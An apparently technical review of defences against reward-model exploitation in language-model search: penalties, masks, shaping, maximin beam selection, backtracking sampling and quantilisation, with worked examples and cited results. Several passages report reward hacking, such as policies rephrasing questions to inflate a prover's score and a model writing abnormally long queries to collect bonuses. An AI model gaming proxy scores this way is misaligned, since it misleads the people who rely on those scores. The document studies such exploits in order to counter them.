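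H(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

where H is a hand-made or learned opinion of the step. With H = −0.5 for openers, the term lowers B's selection score by 0.033 after 14 visits and by 0.0005 after 1,000. Neither method costs more than the computation of P or H. Both leave the averages Q unchanged, so a large enough budget always follows the proxy score in the end.

A bonus that doesn't shrink has the opposite problem. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, trained a language model to answer questions by looking up documents. Their tree search ranks sibling steps by

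V(s) = Q(s) + α · r(s)

where Q(s) is the average score of the node and r(s) is 1 if a process reward model judges the step sound and 0 otherwise. They wanted to mark down steps that reach the right answer by luck, for instance after an irrelevant search. Trained on the resulting preferences between steps, the policy gave exactly the right answer to 34.5% of questions on average, compared with 32.7% for a version that used no process reward model. The bonus stays the same however many simulations contradict it, so a wrong verdict never washes out.

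### Rewarding progress

A beam search that keeps the prefixes with the best chance of success may keep a bad step because it follows a good start. Suppose one prefix has a 60% chance of leading to a correct answer and its next step lowers this to 55%, while another prefix's next step raises its chance from 20% to 40%. The search still ranks the first prefix higher.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed adding the change in the chance of success to the score:

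(chance of success after the step) + α · (progress made by the step)

With the numbers above, the second prefix wins if α exceeds 0.6. Progress is the change in a potential, the chance of success. If the values are exact, the progress terms of a whole answer add up to its correctness (1 or 0) minus a constant, so they don't change which finished answers are best. The search also chooses its final answer by the outcome score alone.

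Setlur and colleagues measure a step's progress by how much it changes a different policy's chance of success. They use this second policy, called the prover, because a weak policy fails after almost any step, so its own chance barely changes. A very strong prover's chance also barely changes, because it succeeds after almost any step. If the prover is best-of-K with a perfect judge, a step that raises a single attempt's chance from 10% to 30% raises the prover's from 34% to 76% at K = 4, but only from 97% to nearly 100% at K = 32. In their tests with a 2-billion-parameter policy, K = 4 worked better than K = 2 or K = 32.

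On competition mathematics, beam search with progress rewards was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model. The paper's abstract reports that it was 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient, but the results section reports 10 times for the two smaller policies and 5 times for the largest. In later tests of step-by-step search, Cinquin and colleagues (2025) found no gain over best-of-8, and Joo and Klabjan (2026) found that beam search with a process reward model sometimes did worse than best-of-N. Both studies used other scorers, so they don't directly test progress rewards.

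The estimates of progress are also proxies that a policy can exploit. When Setlur and colleagues trained policies to raise a strong prover's chance of success, the policies learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve the problem after a rephrasing, so these steps scored well without making progress.

### Blocking steps before the search expands them

A mask removes a step from the menu before the search can take it. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, write the masked policy as

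π′(a | s) = π(a | s) · S(s, a) / Z

where S(s, a) is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a forbidden one, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. If the mask allows nothing, a default policy takes over.

In the running example, masking openers leaves 94.7% A and 5.3% C. Mean quality is then 5.95 at N = 8 and 4.09 at N = 64, compared with 5.63 and 4.97 when the opener is deleted from the winner instead. Unlike deletion, masking stops B prefixes from crowding out the others and uses none of the budget on them. The search therefore draws more of both A and C, and at N = 64 a C answer nearly always wins.

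Correcting the search's choice afterwards can achieve nearly the same result if the search returns more than its top answer. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a version of their shield that receives a ranked list of actions and takes the first safe one. In the running example, this shield would skip the B answers and return the highest-scoring A or C, for a mean quality of 5.99 at N = 8. It works with an already trained policy, but in a tree search it cannot recover prefixes that the search dropped before making the list.

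Masks can work better than large penalties during training. Shperberg and colleagues tested this in a small grid world, where an agent earned 10 points for reaching a goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into hidden lava. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent mostly learned to stand still, and the researchers suspect that repeated large losses taught it to avoid moving. The same algorithm learned the best route when it kept a table of past fatal moves and was blocked from repeating them. Ten agents sharing one table learned about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables.

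That experiment gave the agents a correct label for every fatal move, which designers of a text search don't have. The move that causes a disaster is often not the last one before it. If every action after a certain point leads to the same bad end, the mask has to block the action that leads to that point. Alshiekh and colleagues can compute such points in advance because they have a simplified model of the environment and solve it as a game that assumes the worst case. Nobody has a comparable model for identifying which early sentence commits an argument to a false conclusion.

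A table of forbidden moves also works only if the same situations recur, and long pieces of text rarely repeat word for word. A mask for text therefore has to generalise, usually with a trained classifier, which can block good steps and allow bad ones. A good answer that loses points to a mistaken penalty may still win on its other merits, but an answer that the mask blocks is excluded whatever its score. If a mask wrongly blocks 1% of good steps, independently of one another, it blocks 18% of good 20-step answers. This matters little if the policy can write many equally good answers, but a problem with only one workable approach may become unsolvable.

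### Keeping prefixes that differ from one another

Joo and Klabjan leave the scores and the menu alone and change how the beam selects. Instead of the m highest-scoring prefixes, their maximin rule keeps the set of m prefixes that maximises

(sum of the scores) − w · √(sum of K(i, j) over all pairs i, j in the set)

K(i, j) measures how similar two prefixes are, from 0 for unrelated prefixes to 1 for identical ones. The program computes K from the process reward model's internal activations. The sum includes each prefix paired with itself. The weight w represents how large the scorer's errors may be.

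Joo and Klabjan derive the formula by assuming that the scorer's error varies smoothly, so that similar prefixes have similar errors, and that w limits the error's overall size. The subtracted term then equals the largest total error the chosen set can have, so the rule picks the set with the best guaranteed total quality. A beam full of similar prefixes is risky because the scorer may overrate all of them together.

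In the running example, treat prefixes of the same type as identical and those of different types as unrelated, and set w = 3. For a beam of two, the candidate sets score as follows:

| Set | Sum of scores | Subtracted term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, B | 16 | 6.00 | 10.00 |
| B, A | 15 | 4.24 | 10.76 |
| B, C | 15.5 | 4.24 | 11.26 |

The rule replaces one of the two B prefixes with C, but still leaves A out. With a beam of three, it keeps one of each, so the good prefix survives. But if the program then chooses the finished answer by R, B wins again. The rule can't correct this final choice, because the subtracted term is w for every candidate when only one item is chosen.

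The protection also depends on the gap in scores. Joo and Klabjan prove that the rule will replace a beam of similar bad prefixes if the best viable prefix scores only slightly lower than the weakest of them. A larger w allows a larger gap. Without true step scores to calibrate w, they estimate it from how much the step scores vary within an answer. An exploit that raises every step's score by the same amount looks stable by this measure, so the rule would treat the scorer as reliable.

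Joo and Klabjan tested the rule with two small policies, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, at budgets of 16 and 64. The table shows the gain in percentage points over an ordinary beam search with the same process reward model. AIME is a competition for strong school students, with 30 problems each year.

| Policy and budget | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Mean relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
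| Qwen, 16 | +1.5 | +4.4 | +7.8 | +2.3 | 28% |
| Qwen, 64 | +1.8 | +2.2 | +1.1 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Phi, 16 | +0.9 | +0.6 | +4.5 | 0.0 | 26% |
| Phi, 64 | −0.2 | +3.8 | +1.1 | +1.1 | 9% |

The abstract reports average gains of 17–35%, but the last column shows the relative gains calculated from the paper's accuracy figures. The two large gains come mainly from AIME 2024. Phi's accuracy there doubled from 4.4% to 8.9%, but that is little more than one extra problem out of 30. The paper's text also gives one AIME result as a rise from 6.7% to 13.3%, while its table lists 7.8% and 8.9%.

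The rule was still best or tied for best in 14 of 16 comparisons and never did worse than best-of-N, with gains of up to 4.5 points. On MATH-500, it beat ordinary beam search every time. It needs no training, and choosing the set added only about 0.3% to the running time.

In another test, Joo and Klabjan added random noise to the step scores on 100 problems. With a standard deviation of 1, the ordinary search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and the maximin search lost 1.4%. The exact sizes of these losses are uncertain because the paper gives two figures, 76% and 71%, for the ordinary search's accuracy on these problems without added noise. The test also added noise independently to each score, whereas the rule is mainly meant to handle errors that similar prefixes share.

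### Sampling with backtracking

Beam search can't return to a prefix it has dropped. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proposes VGB, a random walk that can go backwards as well as forwards. VGB aims to sample each answer y with probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β), as the best policy under a KL penalty would, rather than to find the top-scoring answer.

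A simpler method builds such an answer one step at a time, choosing each step in proportion to its probability under the policy times an estimated value V of the new prefix. With perfect values this gives the right distribution, but small errors can add up. In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, an answer is a string of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and all strings without a *c* are equally good. If the estimate is 10% too high for every prefix that ends in *a*, the method picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 400 letters, this moves about 37% of the total probability to strings with more *a*'s.

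VGB adds a backward move. At each prefix, the walk chooses among these options:

- extend the prefix by a step, with weight (probability of the step) × (value of the longer prefix)
- remove the last step, with weight (value of the current prefix)

If the values are consistent, the forward weights add up to the value of the current prefix, so the walk goes back half the time. If the current prefix has an inflated value of 0.8 but its continuations average 0.2, the backward weight is 0.8 out of a total of 1.0. The walk then goes back 80% of the time, so low values later on can undo an early mistake.

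In the long run, the walk crosses each link between two prefixes equally often in both directions. A finished answer has only one link, to the prefix just before it, and the weight of that link depends on the policy's probability and the final score. Errors in the intermediate values change how long the walk takes, but not how often it visits each finished answer relative to the others.

The walk is slower than a single pass. If the values are always within a constant factor of the truth, the walk takes on the order of H² moves for an answer of H steps, and it may restart about H times before it ends on a finished answer. A modified version avoids the restarts, but a 100-step answer could still take around 10,000 moves, ignoring constants, compared with 100 for a single pass. If the errors are small only on average, the guarantee is weaker and the bound on time grows with H⁵.

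The guarantee of reaching the exact target also requires exact final scores, so VGB corrects errors in prefix values but reproduces errors in R. In the running example with β = 1, mean quality would be 6.54, the same as with the KL penalty itself and below the 6.75 of the policy without search. Running the walk for longer doesn't reduce quality further, whereas best-of-N falls to 4.97 at N = 64.

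Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB mostly on tasks where a program can check the finished answer, such as completing strings of brackets. In another test, a small language model wrote test cases for a Python function. The lengths of the valid test cases matched the target distribution better with VGB than with the step-by-step method, with errors of 70 (standard error about 8) and 92 (about 7) respectively. The practical version of VGB stops at the first finished answer, which can bias the results. The Python test also used exact final scores, so it doesn't show how VGB performs when there is an exploit in finished answers. One bracket test measured accuracy with a learned value function, and no setting tried for two rival methods was both more accurate and more varied than VGB.

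### Drawing at random from the top fraction

Quantilisation ranks the policy's possible answers by R, takes the top fraction p, and draws one at random in proportion to the policy's own probabilities. No answer can become more than 1/p times as likely as it was under the policy. The expected harm from an exploit is therefore at most 1/p times what it would be without search, however severe the exploit is. In practice, a program can draw N answers and pick at random among the top pN.

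Best-of-N has a similar limit, since it makes no answer more than N times as likely. Quantilisation has the advantage that p stays fixed as N grows, so extra candidates only make the cut-off more accurate.

This works well against rare exploits. Suppose again that C answers make up 0.01% of the output and the program strips the opener before scoring. A draw from the top 1% returns a C answer 1% of the time, and mean quality is 6.97. Best-of-10,000 returns a C answer 63% of the time, and mean quality is 5.10.

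It fails against common exploits. In the original running example, B and C together fill the top 10% of the ranking:

| Fraction p | Mean q |
|---|---|
| 100% (no selection) | 6.75 |
| 50% | 6.50 |
| 25% | 6.00 |
| 10% | 4.50 |
| 5% | 5.00 |

Every choice of p below 100% makes the result worse, because the top of the ranking is worse than the rest. The designers can't tell this from the scores alone. Quantilisation also limits how often good answers are returned, as strictly as it does bad ones. If R correctly ranked one brilliant proof first among 10,000 answers, a draw from the top 1% would return it only once in a hundred tries.

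### Searching less

The easiest change is to cap the search budget, which also reduces compute. Joo and Klabjan's analysis implies that a cap gives bad prefixes fewer chances to score well by luck, but a cap also makes the search more likely to sample no viable step. If a fifth of the policy's next steps are viable, a sample of 4 contains none 41% of the time, and a sample of 16 contains none only 3% of the time. A tight cap therefore does the most harm on hard problems, where viable steps are rare.

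The right cap depends on the type of search. In the running example, best-of-N does harm even at N = 2, so it is best not to search at all. Monte Carlo tree search with c = 1.25 still returns an A answer after 100 simulations because the policy's prior favours A. It starts to return B only after about 500.

A useful cap on tree search has to count scored steps, because the number of finished answers can also understate how much selection takes place. Suppose an exploit appears in one out of 1,000 next steps, and answers have 20 steps. Best-of-8 generates 160 steps, and at least one contains the exploit 15% of the time. A beam search with 24 candidates per step generates 480 steps, which raises the chance to 38%, although it finishes only a few answers. The beam search can also select the exploit as soon as it appears and build on it.

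Training the policy on the search's winners can undo a cap on search, because exploits become more common with each round and the same small budget then finds them more often. Stopping the training early also limits how far the process follows the proxy score, but neither limit corrects the score's errors.

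## Why are penalties and search-time shaping used together?

A penalty changes which finished answer counts as best, while search-time shaping changes which answers a limited search finishes. A small tree shows that neither can replace the other.

### A tree with two prefixes

Suppose a search can begin an answer in two ways. A flattering prefix scores 8 and leads to a B answer, and a plain prefix scores 7 and leads to an A answer. Each finished answer has the same raw score as its prefix. The penalty subtracts 2 points from the finished B answer. The shaping potential is −2 at the flattering prefix and 0 everywhere else, so it cancels out when the program finishes the answer. The table shows which answer the program returns.

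| Set-up | Beam of one | Beam of two |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | B | B |
| Penalty alone | B | A |
| Shaping alone | A | B |
| Both | A | A |

With the penalty alone, a beam of one keeps the B prefix, which scores 8, and drops the plain A prefix, which scores 7. The penalty lowers the finished B answer to 6, but the program still returns it because it has no other answer to compare it with. A beam of two finishes both answers and returns A, which scores 7 to B's 6.

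With shaping alone, a beam of one keeps the plain prefix, A, which scores 7 against B's 6. A beam of two keeps both prefixes, so B gets its 2 points back and wins 8 to 7. With both shaping and a penalty, A leads 7 to 6 among the prefixes and among the finished answers. Any penalty above 1 and any potential below −1 would give the same table.

### More prefixes than places in the beam

A beam of two keeps everything in this small tree. Real searches sample many more prefixes than they keep, which makes each tool more useful by itself. Suppose the policy writes 95% A answers and 5% B answers, and the program samples 64 first steps, keeps the best and finishes them all. It then returns a B answer this often:

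| Beam | Neither | Penalty alone | Shaping alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 96% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 96% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 96% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 | 96% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| 64 | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |

The penalty alone fails when B prefixes fill the whole beam. A batch contains about three B prefixes on average, so a beam of eight nearly always has room for an A prefix. Shaping alone fails when there are too few A prefixes to fill the beam, which happens only if the beam keeps almost every prefix. For beams between about 8 and 50, either method is enough on its own.

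Using both matters more when the exploit is common. If half of the policy's answers were of type B, a beam of 32 would return a B answer 55% of the time with the penalty alone and 45% of the time with shaping alone, but almost never with both. Training on search results can make an exploit this common. In the earlier five-round example, B answers reached 47% of the policy's output after three rounds.

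### What the argument assumes

Both tools need a detector for the unwanted feature. In the full running example, the detector recognises openers but not unsupported claims, so C answers escape the penalty and the shaping. With a beam of two, mean quality is as follows:

| Set-up, applied to openers only | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.63 | 4.97 |
| Penalty alone | 5.92 | 4.85 |
| Shaping alone | 5.99 | 4.11 |
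| Both | 5.99 | 4.11 |

At N = 64, using the penalty and search-time shaping together is worse than using neither, because the combination lets more C answers through. The penalty alone does less damage because B prefixes still displace some C answers.

Combining the tools also adds little protection if they rely on the same detector, because any opener it misses escapes both. In the earlier example of a policy that writes only A and B, if the detector misses one opener in five, the program returns a B answer 47% of the time with 64 samples and a beam of two. This would fall to about 20% if the penalty used a different detector that also missed one opener in five but made its mistakes independently.

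Shaping also requires the feature to be visible in the prefix. If the flattery comes at the end of an answer, the potential cannot mark an early prefix, so only the penalty has an effect.

A visible feature can also mislead the search. Suppose the flattering prefix in the small tree leads to an excellent answer with q = 9 and R = 10, although the prefix itself still scores only 8. With the penalty alone, a beam of one finishes this answer and returns it. With shaping, the beam drops the prefix before reaching that answer, so the program returns the A answer, with or without the penalty. A beam of two with both the penalty and shaping finishes both answers and returns the excellent one, which scores 8 against 7 for the A answer.

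### Language-model searches that combine the two

Many tree searches put a cost on each step and count it in the total. The same term then guides the search and changes which result is best. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) does this for Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols. Each step of a proof receives the reward

−(1 + βb + αt + τh)

where b is a penalty for increasing the number of proof methods that could apply next, t is a penalty for slow steps, h is a penalty for steps that exceed a time limit, and β, α and τ are weights. The penalty b steers the search towards states with few options, which tend to be closer to the end of a proof.

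These penalties don't cancel out the way a potential does. If β is 0.5, a ten-step proof whose branching penalties add up to 6 has a total of 13 (10 + 0.5 × 6), while a twelve-step proof with no such penalties has a total of 12. The search would then prefer the longer proof. This is a small loss if a program can check every proof, because the preferred proof is still valid, but an essay or a piece of advice has no such check.

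The weight of such a term can be too low or too high. *MARS* (2026) describes an agent for automated AI research that uses Monte Carlo tree search and subtracts a penalty for long execution times from the reward. On 22 machine-learning competitions, the agent did worse when the researchers removed the penalty. When they made it too strong, the search favoured fast, trivial programs over better, slower ones. These results support using a moderate penalty inside a search, but they don't separate the penalty's effect on the final ranking from its effect on which branches the search explored.

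*DeepSearch* (2025) changed only the search. It chose the next prefix to extend from anywhere in the tree and tested several bonuses for depth. On 1,200 samples from very hard mathematics problems, a bonus proportional to depth cut the time per tree from 1,180 to 481 seconds. With this bonus, the average reward was −0.76, compared with −0.65 for a bonus that grew with the square root of depth and −0.82 for ordinary Monte Carlo tree search. The exploration method therefore affected quality even though no penalty changed the final ranking.

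The closest language-model experiment to the four-way comparison combines a restricted search with a better scorer but uses no penalty. *CMCTS* (2025) limited the steps available to a Monte Carlo tree search for mathematics and added a process reward model. Average accuracy was 87.1% with both changes and 81.7% without the reward model. The gap was wider on the MATH-500 problems, at 84.0% against 76.8%. An ordinary search struggled to improve even with the reward model, and the paper attributes this to the size of the search space.

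*CMCTS* calls the 5.4-point gain synergistic, but the gain shows only what the reward model adds to a restricted search. The reward model and the restriction reinforce each other only if the model adds more to a restricted search than to an ordinary one. The ordinary search's difficulties suggest that it does.

Adding more penalties doesn't always help. In *TreeFlex*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to manage its own search tree while it answered research questions. The model chose which saved node to return to and wrote an instruction for what to do there. In successful searches, training lowered the reward for invalid tool calls and for work outside the instruction.

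The researchers also tested a penalty for instructions that asked for a final answer instead of new evidence. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 46.4% in one comparison and from 47.7% to 44.2% in another. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the declines could be due to chance. Every version kept the other two penalties, so the experiment doesn't show whether those helped.

A model can also exploit terms that reward or punish single steps. *IG-Search* (2026) rewarded a language model for each document search that provided useful information. Average accuracy was 43.0% with this reward and 40.3% without it. In other versions the paper tested, however, an overwhelming penalty made the model avoid searching, and the model could collect a larger total bonus by writing abnormally long queries.

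### Filters and penalties in safe reinforcement learning

In control research, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) more directly compares a filter alone with a filter plus a penalty. It tests masking, projection onto the nearest safe action, and action replacement, which may substitute an unrelated safe action.

In their main test, agents had to keep a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, at a fixed position. They trained agents with five common learning algorithms, using ten random seeds for each. Without a penalty, replacement gave the highest average reward of the three methods. They also tested replacement and projection with a penalty each time the filter changed an action.

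With this penalty, both filters gave higher rewards and intervened less often. The filtered agents also did better than the average of the agents trained without a filter. A simple constant penalty was enough. This comparison excluded masking because a masked agent never proposes an unsafe action, so the penalty would never apply.

They also tried training on the corrected action, so that the agent learned from the action that was carried out. This helped with projection but reduced performance with replacement, even alongside the penalty. They suspect that a replacement often differs so much from the agent's own choice that some algorithms learn badly from it.

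The main comparison didn't include agents trained with a penalty but without a filter, so it doesn't show that the combination beats a penalty alone. The drone study by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did include such agents, though with a different kind of penalty. When tested with the filter on, these agents did about as well as the best combination, although training with the filter prevented almost all violations.

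Later experiments gave mixed results. Markgraf and colleagues compared projection alone with projection plus a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction, using four tasks, two learning algorithms (TD3 and A2C) and four penalty weights. The table shows the average test return after seven training runs. Values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Algorithm | Filter alone | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
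|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | TD3 | −11.5 | −13.2 | −29.3 | −23.3 | −45.5 |
| Pendulum | A2C | −177.1 | −32.9 | −24.6 | −114.2 | −156.4 |
| Quadrotor | TD3 | −49.4 | −49.8 | −43.8 | −43.3 | −42.8 |
| Quadrotor | A2C | −66.1 | −50.5 | −52.8 | −50.3 | −51.5 |
| Navigation | TD3 | −34.2 | −34.2 | −32.7 | −39.1 | −48.1 |
| Navigation | A2C | −19.5 | −22.0 | −41.3 | −50.2 | −56.1 |
| Building energy | TD3 | −16.1 | −18.7 | −20.0 | −23.1 | −20.9 |
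| Building energy | A2C | −14.1 | −14.1 | −13.9 | −13.7 | −13.4 |

The penalty helped A2C greatly on the pendulum, where the filter alone worked badly and intervened about 170 times on average. A penalty weight of 0.5 reduced that average to less than one. The penalty also helped A2C on the quadrotor. In three of the table's eight rows, every penalty weight gave a worse return than the filter alone. One of these was TD3 on the pendulum, where the filter hardly ever intervened even without a penalty, so there was almost nothing to correct. Most of the smaller differences in the table are well within the spread between runs.

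For A2C on the navigation task, the penalty failed even to reduce filter interventions, which rose from an average of 57 with the filter alone to 100 at the two highest penalty weights. In this task, an obstacle always lies between the robot and its goal, so the best safe move is often right at the edge of what the filter allows. In the pendulum and quadrotor tasks, the target state is itself safe, so a policy that avoids triggering the filter usually also does the task well.

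By analogy, penalising flattering openers should be fairly harmless, because good answers don't need them. Penalising agreement with the user would be more like the navigation task, because the user is often right.

These experiments support combining the tools, but for a different reason than in the small tree. In the tree, the penalty has to correct the final ranking because the search may finish the B answer. In safe reinforcement learning, the filter already controls which actions are taken, and the penalty discourages the agent from proposing actions that the filter will change. The results are therefore more relevant to a policy trained behind a filter than to a search with a fixed policy.

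### When is one tool enough?

The small tree needs two corrections because the same error affects both the prefix's score and the finished answer's score. A better scorer could correct both. If it gave the flattering prefix and the B answer a score of 5, the program would return A with either beam, without any penalty or potential. A better scorer could also correct the scores of the C answers, which neither the penalty nor the potential fixes.

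The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) argues that the success of any search depends on the quality of its reward function. It cites a program-repair system that trains two reward models on the results of running code, and reports that such signals are more reliable than a single learned judge.

Kim and colleagues found that existing process reward models did no better than a majority vote on questions that require looking up documents, so they trained one to check whether each step followed logically and had support in the documents. Their search already favoured short answers by discounting the score at each step. Removing the new scorer lowered accuracy from 44.1% to 41.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only from 12.5% to 12.3% on MuSiQue. A specialised scorer can therefore help a search that already penalises length, though the benefit varies between tasks.

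An exact score for finished answers needs no penalty, so the only remaining problem is reaching good answers. *Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, guides its Monte Carlo tree search with a learned estimate, prunes near-duplicate branches, and scores finished answers with fixed rules. Errors in the estimate can waste the search budget or make the search miss a good answer, but they can't make a wrong finished answer outrank a correct one. Conversely, best-of-N needs no shaping of prefixes because it finishes every answer it samples.

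A penalty can also do both jobs if the search includes it from the start. Monte Carlo tree search does this when it completes each answer and backs up the penalised score. In the running example, the average for B then falls from 0.80 to 0.60, and the search shifts away from B without a separate potential. For beam search, designers could train the process reward model to predict penalised scores, which would lower the flattering prefix's score to 6. The −2 potential is in effect a hand-set estimate of the same penalty, and designers can change it without retraining the model.

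An exact mask is simpler still because it has no weights to set. If it blocks the flattering prefix in the small tree, the program returns A with either beam. Krasowski and colleagues found masking easy to use when an agent has a limited list of actions. For continuous controls, their version could represent the safe actions only as a box centred on the full range, which excluded some safe actions. This version worked well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor.
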